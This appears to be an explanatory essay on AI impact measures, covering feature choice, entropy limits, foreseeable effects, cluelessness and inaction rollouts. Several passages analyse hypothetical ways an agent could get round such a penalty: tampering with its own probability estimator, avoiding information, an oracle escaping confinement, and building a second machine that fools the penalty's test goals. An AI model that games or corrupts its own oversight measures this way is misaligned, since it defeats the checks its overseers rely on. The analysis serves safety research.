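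The total would also be a poor guide to what matters. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's argument, in which an AI realises that its actions have put the Earth slightly off balance, and that within a billion years this will change the planets' orbits. Compared with moving that much mass, killing all humans has a trivial impact. Eight billion people weigh about 4 × 10^11 kilograms, and the Earth weighs 6 × 10^24. Carrying every human body 10,000 kilometres therefore counts as much as shifting the Earth by less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

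Restricting the list to large objects such as animals, mountains and planets does not solve this, because planets still dominate the list. Naiff and Goel conclude that a natural coarse-graining from small things to large ones can't replace a judgement about what is relevant to people.

In his comments on Armstrong's post, Donald Hobson suggested choosing features by how well they predict. In his example, someone shakes a box of sand. The sand's total mass and average speed are useful features because they help predict, in simple terms, what the sand will do next. Putting the exact position of atom number 12,345 through a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string of digits, also gives a precise fact about the box, but that fact is useless for prediction.

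Hobson makes this more precise using phase space. Knowing a feature's value narrows the possible microstates to some region. By Liouville's theorem, the region keeps its volume over time, but it may become very convoluted, as the left half of the square did under the baker's map. The region of a *good descriptive measure* stays simple. In a solar system that obeys Newton's laws, total energy is a perfect measure because it never changes. The positions and velocities of the large bodies are good measures for a long time, those of single specks of dust are poor, and a hash of everything is useless within a second.

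He then defines reversibility in terms of these measures. The robot has one hour to act and another hour to put things right. An action is reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring all the good measures close to what they would have been if it had done nothing, even if it doesn't actually do so.

This could explain why the salts matter in one bucket and not in another. Suppose someone will later pour the water from one bucket into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts are wrong. The buckets look the same today, but the state of the reactor is part of many good measures, so the robot must leave that bucket alone. If someone is going to tip the other bucket into the pool anyway, the difference soon disappears. Hobson called this a rough sketch and said he would not be surprised if it failed.

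Armstrong answered that people's idea of "similar enough" doesn't match a physical one. People who just need some liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the widow would accept no replacement. Hobson's definition gets both cases wrong. Alcohol and water are easy to tell apart and stay different for years, so swapping them changes a good measure even if nobody minds. The widow's water differs from other water only in its history, so the good measures stay the same when the robot replaces it, at least until she finds out.

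Features that last also tend to be the wrong ones to emphasise. Hobson notes that the crystal structure of a rock is a good measure because it will be the same next year, but hardly anyone cares about it. The positions of the planets are among the best measures, which raises Armstrong's problem with the orbits again. Predictability can rule out hashes and single molecules as features, but it does not determine how much the remaining features should count.

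A theorem by John Wentworth describes more rigorously which information remains at a distance. It applies to any network of random variables in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, such as a long row of small magnets where each tends to point the same way as the magnets next to it.

The row starts in state X⁰. At each step, a computer picks some magnets that are not next to each other and redraws their directions at random, with odds that depend on their neighbours. After T steps, the row is in state Xᵀ. Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem states that any groups of magnets in Xᵀ that are at least 2T places apart are independent given X⁰. After ten steps, for instance, two magnets twenty places apart are related only through the initial state, because an influence can move only one place per step and so no single redraw can have affected both.

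The initial state therefore contains everything that distant parts of the row share. Most of that state is irrelevant, because the repeated redrawing erases its details. Wentworth wants to discard these details and keep a short summary of what is left. For repeated rolls of a biased die, such a summary might be the bias. One roll gives information about the next only because both depend on the bias, so anyone who knows the bias can ignore the earlier rolls when predicting the next one.

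Using the theorem to choose features is an inference, because the theorem is not about impact. A designer could list only the quantities that still carry information about distant parts of the world. The list would probably include the temperature of a room but not the path of one molecule. Choosing features this way would give a physical reason for the coarse descriptions that most impact measures assume.

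The theorem does not show which effects of a real action will spread, because its T steps are steps of a sampling procedure and not of physical time. The "light cone" is therefore an analogy. Wentworth also leaves open how to find a summary that is both short and approximately right. One reader objected that the theorem lets anyone draw the boundaries between distant regions wherever they like. Wentworth hopes that different boundaries lead to nearly the same summary, but he has not proved it. Even a perfect summary would include the orbits of the planets with no indication of whether they matter more than people do.

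### Limits on energy and entropy

A designer could also limit one physical quantity instead of listing features. The pink cars are a good test, because owners noticing the new colour should not count as a side effect, whereas pink nanomachines that keep replicating should. Arbital considers separating the two by how typical they are, since most ways of painting a car pink make people notice and few produce replicating machines. But an AI asked to shut down a nuclear power station should release as little radioactivity as possible, even if shutdowns typically release more.

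In the same discussion of the bucket, Hobson proposed that the robot must not *knowingly* affect large amounts of energy in a predictable direction. It may shuffle a pack of cards that is already well shuffled, even if a lot depends on the order. It may also move around without considering its effect on the weather, because it is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But if it works out how to cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow, it must not do so. The rule would also stop it from setting off nuclear weapons or building a nanomachine that consumes the Earth.

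The rule does well with these examples because all of the disasters involve enormous amounts of energy. Smaller harms can fall well below its limit. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, while the sunlight coming through a large window can amount to 1,000 watts. If the robot may draw the curtains, the direct effect of killing someone in the room is also well within the limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 2,500 watts per person. Even if the robot counts all the energy the victim would have used, the loss is much less than the power of one car on a motorway. But an AI that runs an electricity grid has to redirect billions of watts every day.

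Fowler, a contributor to online discussions of AI safety, has suggested limiting entropy production instead. The agent predicts how much entropy per second its surroundings will produce if it acts and if it does nothing, and the difference has to stay below some value δ. The proposal is meant for what Naiff and Goel call the strawberry problem, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Fowler conjectures that economically useful tasks require much less entropy production than an existential disaster does.

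The proposal has the advantage that it does not saturate. The total heat that a room gives off hardly depends on which way each molecule moves, so the agent can estimate it without predicting chaotic details. But *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* defines entropy production for coarse-grained macrostates, so setting a budget requires choosing the cells. Physicists have a standard choice for heat and pressure, but it takes no account of what people value. Under that choice, smashing the vase produces practically the same entropy as putting it back.

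The bigger question is whether a disaster has to produce a lot of entropy at the start. Suppose the pink paint contains a single machine that needs as much energy to copy itself as a bacterium does, roughly a billionth of a joule, and that the number of machines doubles every hour. The first machine then gives off about 3 × 10^-13 watts of heat. Entropy production is this power divided by the temperature of the surroundings, so at 20 °C a limit of 100 megawatts corresponds to about 340,000 joules per kelvin every second. For simplicity, the table gives the limits in watts.

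| Limit on extra heat | What the limit is comparable to | Doublings until the machines exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 watt | Less than the robot needs to lift the vase | 42 |
| 100 megawatts | A large factory | 69 |
| 17 gigawatts | Painting every car in the world within a year | 76 |
| 20 terawatts | All human energy use | 86 |

The third row assumes 1.5 billion cars and 100 kilowatt-hours to paint and dry each one. An AI that paints them in the ordinary way needs a limit of at least 17 gigawatts. If it releases the machines instead, they stay below that limit for about three days. Ten hours later, if they have not run out of material, they produce as much heat as all of humanity. Lowering the limit until the robot could not even lift a vase would make the machines exceed it only 34 hours sooner.

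Fowler's conjecture may therefore be right about the total entropy of a disaster and still not make the agent safe. The AI would have to count the heat that later generations of machines will produce, wherever they are. Fowler uses the *predicted* change, so an AI that looks far enough ahead would reject the machines before releasing the first one. But he limits the prediction to the local region, and the machines could leave it. In this case the AI's forecast protects people, and it would work about as well with a limit on the number of machines instead of entropy.

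Fowler also mentions a use for entropy that does not depend on forecasts. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature produces at least 2.8 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so the heat a computer gives off puts an upper limit on how much it can have searched for plans. A computer that draws 1,000 watts can erase at most about 4 × 10^23 bits per second. As Fowler acknowledges, this is many orders of magnitude more than today's computers can erase with that much power, so for now the limit hardly restricts them.

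Sunlight creates a further gap, even for an AI with perfect forecasts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, around 6,000 times humanity's energy use, and nearly all of it turns into heat whatever happens on the ground. If the machines ran on sunlight and covered the ocean with a layer as dark as the water, the ocean would give off almost as much heat as before. The entropy produced per second would hardly change, but the machines would block the light that most sea life depends on.

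## Counting only the effects that can be foreseen

Coarse-graining leaves single molecules out of the comparison, but chaos can amplify their effects until they change the features being compared. A few months after the robot lifts its vase, the weather is different from what it would have been, and so is the air pressure in Dhaka, one of the features meant to reveal a dangerous AI. Naiff and Goel describe how lifting a finger could, through the weather, delay a conception by seconds, so that the parents have a genetically different child. Almost any action will eventually change many of the features, however carefully a designer chooses them.

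The usual solution is to count only the effects the agent can predict. Before acting, the agent estimates how likely each coarsely described outcome is if it acts and if it does nothing. Impact is the difference between the two predictions.

### A breakfast that decides an election

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. It serves apricots instead of biscuits, partly causing the voter to choose Alice over Bob, and that vote gets Alice elected. The consequences may be enormous, but Armstrong and Levinstein would not call the breakfast high-impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close. They want to count the changes that one could predict before the event (*ex ante*).

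Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that a single vote will decide the election, and that apricots raise the voter's chance of choosing Alice from 50 to 60 per cent. Serving them raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001. Now suppose the AI has learned that everyone else's votes will produce a tie, and that this voter will choose Alice after apricots and Bob after biscuits. Serving apricots instead of biscuits now raises Alice's chance of winning from 0 to 1, so its impact is 100,000 times as large.

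Armstrong and Levinstein count the AI's limitations as an advantage here. If it has trouble predicting an outcome, its two probabilities for that outcome will tend to be close together, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. An agent can't aim at a result it can't predict, so any forecast good enough to guide a harmful plan is also good enough to raise the penalty for it.

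### The difference between probabilities and the probability of a difference

The agent has to make the two forecasts separately and then subtract one from the other. If it directly estimates how different the two worlds will be, it penalises random differences, as in the town where the agent steadied the temperature. Armstrong explained why in a 2012 post, using the example of a hurricane. An agent may have no idea where its action will move the hurricane and still be almost certain that it will end up somewhere else.

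Suppose a hurricane will strike one of 100 regions, each with a probability of 1 per cent. If the agent twitches, the disturbance means the region is picked again at random. Each region's forecast probability is 1 per cent with or without the twitch, so the difference between the forecasts is zero. But the probability that the hurricane strikes the same region in both cases is only 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the twitch changes which region is struck 99 per cent of the time.

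The table adds two actions that favour one region, number 7. The middle column gives the total variation between the forecasts.

| Effect of the action | Difference between the forecasts | Probability that a different region is hit |
|---|---|---|
| It does not affect the hurricane | 0 | 0 |
| It redraws the region at random | 0 | 0.99 |
| It redraws the region and doubles the chance for region 7 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
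| It sends the hurricane to region 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A penalty based on the right-hand column is the same for an idle twitch as for a deliberate attack, which is saturation again. It also gives the agent a reason to control the weather. A penalty based on the middle column removes that reason, at least for effects that look random to the agent.

Yudkowsky argued that his objection about butterfly effects applies even to an AI in a sealed box, because the switching of its transistors eventually disturbs the world outside. Another commenter on Armstrong's post replied with a simplified model in which a hurricane forms if an odd number of 1,000 small events take place, and the agent can change one of them. The agent's choice always decides whether there is a hurricane. But if the agent is only 99 per cent sure about each of the other 999 events, its choice changes the predicted probability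 by 0.98^999, or about two billionths. To foresee the result, it would need almost perfect information about almost all the events.

### The calculated twitch

Comparing forecasts therefore allows an idle twitch but not a twitch calculated to cause a hurricane, as Hobson's rule about energy does. The agent's intentions make no difference. If the agent has worked out that moving its elbow will send a hurricane to region 7, the two forecasts differ by 0.99, even if the agent only wants to scratch itself.

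Probably no agent could do this calculation long in advance. AI Impacts criticises stories in which an AI says something to its user, the user speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends with the AI in control of the world. Somewhere along the chain, a chaotic system would make the next event unpredictable for any intelligence. AI Impacts adds that controlling the weather would require new adjustments every day to respond to growing uncertainty.

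An agent that wanted a hurricane would then need to make many small pushes. If each of 200 pushes raised the probability of a hurricane by 0.005, together they would raise it from 0 to 1. A penalty that adds up over time would count the whole change, but a separate limit of 0.01 on each action would allow every push.

Counting only foreseeable effects also leaves the agent with an incentive to offset the effects it *does* foresee. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, telling a user that a computer program will eventually halt. The answer makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this and, to offset the effect, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. No oracle could trace a sneeze that far, but a more ordinary effect would create the same incentive.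 In another commenter's variant, the answer completes a proof that will lead to a new energy technology, and refusing to answer would show the researchers how important the question is. The oracle therefore has no option without large foreseeable effects. Comparing forecasts can't solve this problem, because chaos doesn't cause it.

### A poison with unknown victims

Arbital suggests that counting only foreseeable effects may confuse what an AI knows about its effects with the effects themselves. Its example is an AI that might be allowed to release poisons into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

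Suppose an AI could release a poison in a town of a million people, where about 25 people die on an ordinary day. The poison would kill each inhabitant with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the AI can't predict who would die.

| Feature | Probability without the poison | Probability with the poison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular person dies today | 0.000025 | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
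| More than 500 people die today | practically 0 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

If the features describe only individuals and the penalty depends on the largest single change, the penalty does miss the poison. Adding a feature for the total number of deaths is enough to catch it. Total variation over all combinations of features would also catch it, because a day with 25 deaths is easy to distinguish from a day with about 1,025. The objection is therefore a good reason to include totals, but it doesn't refute the repair.

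The repair assigns zero penalty to an action that changes who dies but not how many. If the agent's twitch changes a hurricane's path, and the hurricane kills 500 people wherever it lands, the twitch has almost certainly killed 500 people and saved 500 others. This is easier to accept than the poison case, because standing still was just as likely to cause those deaths.

A harder case is a chemical that may not be poisonous at all. An agent that gives it a 1 per cent chance of being deadly will predict a 1 per cent chance of mass death. That effect should count as foreseeable even though the agent doesn't confidently expect it. Hilary Greaves's philosophical paper on unpredictable consequences, *Cluelessness* (2016), counts effects that are very unlikely either way, provided the choice changes their probability in a definite direction. The 1 per cent risk would then count, but the designer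 would still have to give deaths more weight than broken vases, because an unweighted penalty would treat a 1 per cent risk of either the same.

### When the agent would rather not look

The penalty depends on what the agent knows, so it can change while the action and its effects stay the same. Suppose the agent's weather model improves until it predicts that the hurricane will hit one region if the agent twitches and a different region if it doesn't. In each case, the model assigns probability c to the predicted region and divides the rest equally among the other 99. When c is 1 per cent, all regions are equally likely in both cases, so the penalty for the twitch is 0. The penalty rises to 0.09 when c is 10 per cent, 0.49 at 50 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent. A penalty weight μ that suited the early model may stop the agent from doing anything once the model improves. With a perfect model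 of a deterministic world, every action would again have a large foreseeable impact.

Counting only foreseeable effects gives the agent a reason to stay ignorant, even where chaos plays no part. Suppose a robot has to pull a lever to open a door, and the same lever reverses the position of a sluice gate, which floods a field when open. The robot doesn't know whether the gate is open or closed and considers both equally likely. The chance of a flood is then 50 per cent whether or not it pulls the lever, so the penalty for pulling it is zero. If the robot looks first, it will know whether pulling the lever causes a flood or prevents one, and the penalty is 1 in either case.

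In general, learning more about the present state of the world can never lower the average penalty for a fixed action, because effects in opposite directions cancel in the agent's forecast when it knows little and stop cancelling when it learns more. Looking can still help if it lets the agent choose a better action, as when the robot might find another way through the door. But the agent has no reason to look just to find out what harm it might do.

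One reply is to judge the agent by what it *could* have found out with reasonable effort. This would make the robot responsible for the sluice but not for the hurricane. Someone would have to decide how much effort is reasonable, because an ideal observer who knew every molecule would blame the robot for the hurricane too.

The AI might also change its model. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI calculates R with its own probability estimates, so they ask what happens if it modifies the part that produces those estimates. A designer who defines the estimate as "the output of that box over there" leaves the AI free to tamper with the box. Even with a better definition, the AI might change how it processes data before the data reach the estimator.

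Naiff and Goel compare an agent corrupting its impact estimate to reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task. They think the incentive to corrupt the impact estimate is stronger, because doing so removes an obstacle to the agent's real-world goals, while reward tampering only improves its score.

Armstrong and Levinstein mention the counter-argument that an AI committed to low impact will want its future versions to have low impact too, so it should refuse to change its estimates in a way that would permit drastic plans. They say that this "does not feel fully reassuring". The argument works only if the AI uses its present model to judge a whole plan, including the changed estimates and everything it will do afterwards. With the stepwise baseline, the agent instead judges each action on its own, as if it then stopped. Changing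 a few numbers in its own memory and then staying idle affects almost nothing, so the agent could change its estimates with almost no penalty and use the new ones to calculate the penalty at the next step.

The designer could instead calculate the penalty with a separate model that the agent can't alter. But if the agent's own model becomes better than the protected one, the calculated twitch becomes possible again. The agent can predict that its movement will send the hurricane to region 7, while the protected model still gives each region a 1 per cent chance. The penalty therefore needs a model at least as good as the one the agent uses to plan.

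Even an honest improvement can change what counts as impact, because the agent may start to describe the world in different terms. Naiff and Goel give the example of a person who loses their religious faith and stops regarding private blasphemy as momentous. An AI could similarly stop seeing something as important even though people still care about it. To study such changes, Naiff and Goel suggest testing impact measures in simulated worlds that the agent can only partly observe and must predict with an imperfect model.

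### Lenman's argument about unforeseeable consequences

Consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are, has a similar problem. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that it can't guide anyone, because nobody knows what most of an act's consequences will be.

One of his examples, retold by Shiller in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, is set in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. A bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Hitler's victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

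MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out an argument that the foreseeable consequences of our acts are only a tiny part of the total. Acts that affect which people will exist usually have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many morally important acts affect who will exist, and many trivial acts help to cause other acts that do.

Greaves rejects two arguments that unforeseeable effects don't matter. One is that effects fade like ripples on a pond. But someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and the delay eventually changes which children those people conceive. Everything those children do is then an effect of stopping to help, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

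The other is that good and bad effects cancel out, but random effects cancel only in part. If a million independent effects are each worth plus or minus 1, their total will typically be about 800 in either direction, which is far more than the value of helping one person across a road. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident about which of two acts will *actually* have the better consequences.

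She avoids Lenman's conclusion by comparing expected consequences. Moving a hand to the left might cause a hurricane in Bangladesh, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible one in which keeping the hand still does. The two possibilities should therefore get equal probabilities, so they cancel in the expected value. This is *simple* cluelessness, and comparing forecasts deals with it for the same reason, because the agent subtracts one expectation from the other before it measures how different the worlds will be.

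Lenman objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities if the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the rule gives contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this only shows the rule needs restrictions. People already rely on forms of it, for example when they interpret medical trials. She thinks the hand and the hurricane are clearly a case where it works, although nobody has yet stated exactly when it does.

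An impact measure needs the same restriction. If an agent believed, for no reason, that moving left would cause the hurricane with probability 0.9 and staying still would cause it with probability 0.1, it would penalize itself heavily for moving left. But its forecasts would not be evidence of an actual effect.

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, also argues that ordinary judgements of expected value still hold. It adds that consequentialism could be true even if nobody could apply it, because what matters doesn't depend on whether anyone can track it. An impact measure can't be defended this way, because a definition that the agent can't apply is no use as a penalty.

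### If the world contains real chance

Greaves's solution works even if the future is fully determined, because it concerns only what an agent has reason to believe. Shiller argues that in a world with genuine chance, the effects of most actions on the objective probabilities fade. He measures these effects by "probability shift", another name for total variation.

Shiller's example uses two coins, one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Each toss after the first uses the coin biased towards the previous result. The starting coin makes a difference of 0.96 to the chance of heads on the first toss, 0.66 on the tenth and about 0.017 on the hundredth. (He gives a figure below 0.01 for the hundredth, which is the distance from an even chance.) The starting coin may have affected every later toss, but it hardly changes the odds on the hundredth.

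Shiller thinks history works similarly. Sparing Angie made Hitler's birth possible, but it probably didn't make someone *like* Hitler more likely, because many other chance events came in between. He supports this by counting possible futures. If each of seven billion people shuffled one deck of cards, there would be about 10^469,000,000,000 possible results. By his rough estimate, there are only about 10^100,000,000,000 socially distinct ways for the next 10,000 years to go. So each broad kind of future can come about in a vast number of ways after either choice, and he expects its share of the possibilities to be nearly the same in both cases.

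The counting alone doesn't establish that, because the futures that remain open after an action must also resemble a random sample of those that were open before. Shiller accepts that some special actions have a lasting bias. But if he is right about routine actions, better models would cause less trouble than they do in a deterministic world. If chance determined the hurricane's path after the twitch, even a perfect forecaster would give each of the 100 regions a probability of 1 per cent.

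### Where the cancellation fails

Greaves contrasts the hurricane with *complex* cluelessness, in which we have reasons to think that one act would systematically lead to better unforeseeable consequences, different reasons to think that the other act would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The standard calculation of its benefits counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they later have children of their own and because other families change how many children they choose to have. Greaves also cites a concern that outside funding for health services might weaken the pressure on governments to provide them. These arguments don't come in matching pairs like the stories about the hand, so we have no reason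 to expect their effects to cancel.

An impact measure avoids part of this difficulty because it counts a change in population in either direction, without having to decide whether a larger population is good or bad. But the agent may also be unsure whether its action will increase or decrease the population, and then comparing forecasts can badly underestimate the impact.

Suppose an agent is considering a large health programme, and the feature being measured is whether a country's population will exceed 100 million in fifty years. Without the programme, the probability is 50 per cent. One theory predicts that the programme would raise it to 70 per cent, and another that it would lower it to 30 per cent. If the agent finds the theories equally credible, its forecast with the programme is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 per cent. The penalty is therefore zero, even though both theories predict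 a shift of 20 percentage points. A chemical that might either wipe out a fish stock or make it multiply could escape a penalty in the same way, which is a more serious version of the poison objection.

Greaves explores the idea that an agent in this position should have a range of probabilities rather than one exact set. If the agent's confidence in the first theory can be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the penalty ranges from 0 to 0.04. This is still far below 0.2, because for every probability in the range, the penalty is calculated by averaging the theories' predictions before subtracting.

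The agent could instead calculate the shift separately under each theory and then average the results, which gives 0.2. But if each possible arrangement of air molecules counts as a theory, the hurricane problem returns, because the twitch moves the hurricane under almost every exact arrangement. The designer therefore has to decide which uncertainties the agent should average over before subtracting, such as the positions of molecules, and which call for calculating the shift separately under each possibility, such as how families respond to lower child mortality.

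Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases would be a natural place to draw this line, but Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. A cautious designer could apply the stricter method to any doubtful case. But Greaves thinks complex cases are everywhere, so an agent following this rule would find a large impact in a great many ordinary tasks.

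## Effects that appear late: how long to look ahead and how long an action can be undone

An agent can foresee an effect perfectly and still receive no penalty for it if the effect comes late. Suppose a robot sets up a hammer on a timer next to a vase in step 1, and the hammer falls and breaks the vase in step 10. The stepwise baseline compares each action with stopping now, and the penalty covers only the effects one step ahead. After step 1, the vase is whole whether or not the robot set up the hammer. In step 10, the hammer falls whether or not the robot acts, so the vase is broken in both the actual world and the baseline. Because the comparison never finds a difference in the vase, the robot gets no penalty for breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt.

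Relative reachability does little better. While the robot can still disarm the hammer in one step, setting it up hardly affects reachability, and with a discount of 0.99 the penalty stays below 0.01. Letting the last chance to disarm it pass adds no penalty, because the baseline lets it pass too.

### Rolling the world forward

The usual fix is the *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what happens over a number of steps if the agent does nothing after the first step. Before each action, the agent compares two rollouts, one that starts with the action and one that starts with doing nothing (∅).

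| Step | The robot sets up the hammer, then does nothing | The robot does nothing throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vase whole, timer running | Vase whole |
| 9 | Vase whole, timer running | Vase whole |
| 10 | Vase broken | Vase whole |

The action in step 1 makes no difference to the vase until step 10, so a rollout must cover at least nine further steps to detect the damage. With a rollout that long, the robot is penalized in step 1, when it could still choose a different action.

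Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. This is easy to compute, but it misses everything that happens after that step, and also any harm that has ended by then, such as a power cut from step 3 to step 6. Krakovna and colleagues instead use all later steps. Let V(s) be the value of a state for some purpose, for example 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. The *rollout value* of s is

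RV(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^k V(s_k)

where s_k is the state after k steps of ∅ and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. Without the hammer, the rollout value is 1. With it, the vase is whole for the first nine terms only, so the rollout value is 1 − γ^9. The penalty is the difference, γ^9, or 0.91 for γ = 0.99. Smashing the vase at once would cost 1.

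In a deterministic world nobody has to add up infinitely many terms, because RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s)), where I(s) is again the state after one step of ∅. (The paper prints the last term with an extra factor of 1 − γ, which does not agree with its own sum.)

Because this measure sums first and then subtracts, an early gain can cancel out a later loss. Suppose an action raises the value of some goal from 0.5 to 1 for 69 steps and then reduces it to 0 permanently. With γ = 0.99, the rollout value is 1 − 0.99^69, or about 0.50, the same as without the action, so the penalty is almost zero. Armstrong's post *(In)action rollouts* contains a stricter version that takes the difference at every step and then sums. If gains and losses both count, the penalty under that version is 0.5.

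Chaos increases the computation needed for rollouts, because the agent has to compare forecasts built from many rollouts, not just one rollout for each option. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing forecasts, but in 2021 they knew of no impact measure that did so. The amount of computation helps explain why. An agent that weighs ten possible actions against ∅, with 1,000 rollouts of 500 steps for each, has to predict 5.5 million steps before it makes a move.

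### How far ahead

Naiff and Goel count the need to choose a rollout length among the main problems of the stepwise baseline, because the window must be long enough to include delayed effects. If the window covers nine further steps, an action in step 1 that makes a hammer fall in step 11 is not penalized. One step later, the hammer's fall is already part of the baseline, so the agent never receives a penalty for it. An agent that knows the length of the window therefore has a reason to prefer slow damage to fast damage.

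Slow damage is common even without such a motive. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930, and scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985. A fifty-year rollout starting in 1930 would have ended about five years before that report.

A very long window gives too much weight to trivial actions whose effects grow over time. In Armstrong's example of the planets' orbits, a slight push to the Earth counts as a larger impact than killing everyone because the measure includes displacements up to a billion years later.

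A tiny push to a planet can grow into a large change in its position over hundreds of millions of years. Suppose an AI sends a one-tonne probe away from the Earth at 11 kilometres per second. The recoil changes the Earth's speed by about 2 × 10^-18 metres per second, which moves the planet by less than the width of an atom in a year. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. At that rate, the shift would equal the distance from the Earth to the Sun after about 215 million years. The penalty for launching the probe would therefore be almost zero if impact were measured over a century, but could exceed the penalty for a massacre if it were measured over a billion years.

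Comparing forecasts makes this version of the example much less convincing. Even if the AI knows the Earth's position to within a centimetre, its uncertainty is more than a hundred million times as large as the first year's shift. The uncertainty and the shift grow at the same rate, so the ratio does not change. By the time the shift is a kilometre, the AI can no longer predict where on its orbit the Earth will be, with or without the probe, so the two forecasts are nearly identical. Armstrong's AI can estimate the deviations in advance, which requires a much bigger push or implausibly precise knowledge of the orbits.

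Effects that grow slowly but regularly can be predicted far ahead. Engineers can predict how silt will collect behind a dam for centuries, so each century added to the look-ahead window increases the predicted difference, even if people hardly mind the silt.

### What a discount hides

The rollout value already discounts later effects, which avoids a sharp cut-off. With γ = 0.99, an effect keeps half its weight after 69 steps, 0.66 per cent after 500 and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

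Discounting limits the silt's total impact. Suppose the silt adds a fixed amount of impact every year, and compare it with a permanent harm of constant size. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the silt's total is larger only if each year's addition is more than about 1 per cent of the permanent harm. Without a discount, the silt's total would eventually be larger, however small the additions.

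The discount also makes the agent neglect harms that are late, certain and large. Injuring a thousand people at step 500 adds about as much to the penalty as injuring six or seven people now. Comparing forecasts already allows for the unreliability of distant predictions, because an unreliable forecast gives similar probabilities in both cases, so unreliability doesn't justify the discount. If the agent is sure of the injuries, the discount only reduces the penalty for them. It also rewards postponing harm, since a delay of 69 steps halves the penalty.

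How much the discount reduces the weight of late effects depends on the length of a step, which designers usually choose for other reasons. 500 steps take 50 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, but more than 16 months for a program that makes one decision a day. With one-second steps, a discount of 0.99 per day requires a γ of about 0.99999988.

Discounting later effects does little to reduce the weight of those that multiply. At a discount of 0.99 per hour, the weighted size of an effect increases over time if the effect grows by more than about 1 per cent per hour. Self-copying machines that double every hour therefore still dominate the penalty. So do the draughts the robot makes, which grow until they have changed the weather, unless the designer excludes them by comparing forecasts.

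### What the agent does during the rollout

An inaction rollout predicts what would happen if the agent took one action and then did nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it cannot prepare to land, so the prediction shows a crash and the agent is penalized for an accident that would not have happened. They propose rollouts in which the agent follows a policy other than inaction, such as its current one.

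The comparison then depends on what happens in the other branch. If the agent follows its policy in both branches, the hammer makes almost no difference to the comparison, because the robot sets it up now in one branch and one step later in the other, and the vase breaks in step 10 or step 11. Lindner and colleagues would keep using ∅ in the baseline branch, which avoids this. But if ten actions lead up to the broken vase, the agent may be penalized for the same vase ten times, once for each action.

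Naiff and Goel propose penalizing the agent once, at the beginning, for its whole plan, which is compared with doing nothing for the same period. This allows the jumping agent to land and the robot that leaves the house to close the door behind it. The agent needs a better world model, though, because it must predict the result of every action in the plan. With an inaction rollout, it only has to predict the result of its first action and what happens if it then does nothing.

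Harm can still fall just outside the period. The agent could continue the prediction with ∅ after the plan ends, or the designer could draw the end of the period at random so that the agent can't time damage to come just after it. With a random end, the designer still has to choose a horizon by setting the chance that the comparison ends at each step. If that chance is 1 per cent, the average penalty equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.99.

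### Two ways round the penalty

Rollouts close one serious loophole, in which an agent builds a second machine in one step and then does nothing. Without rollouts, the actual world and the baseline would be the same from then on, so nothing the machine did would count. In an inaction rollout, the machine keeps working while the agent does nothing, so the prediction includes the machine's effects.

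*(In)action rollouts* describes a way to reopen the gap when the penalty measures attainable utility, which is how well the agent would do at a test goal if it waited for some steps and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The agent can build the second machine to detect when the agent starts pursuing a test goal, and then to help or obstruct it until the result matches the baseline. The calculation then shows no change, but the agent never actually pursues the test goals, so the machine can act almost without restriction.

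A commenter doubted that any machine could match the baseline for every goal and every waiting time unless it did nothing. Armstrong replied that the machine only has to detect early which case it is in, and that the agent could signal this to it with a tiny message. He agreed that the argument needed worked examples. The argument still shows that looking further ahead does not help if the agent can control what the imagined cases contain.

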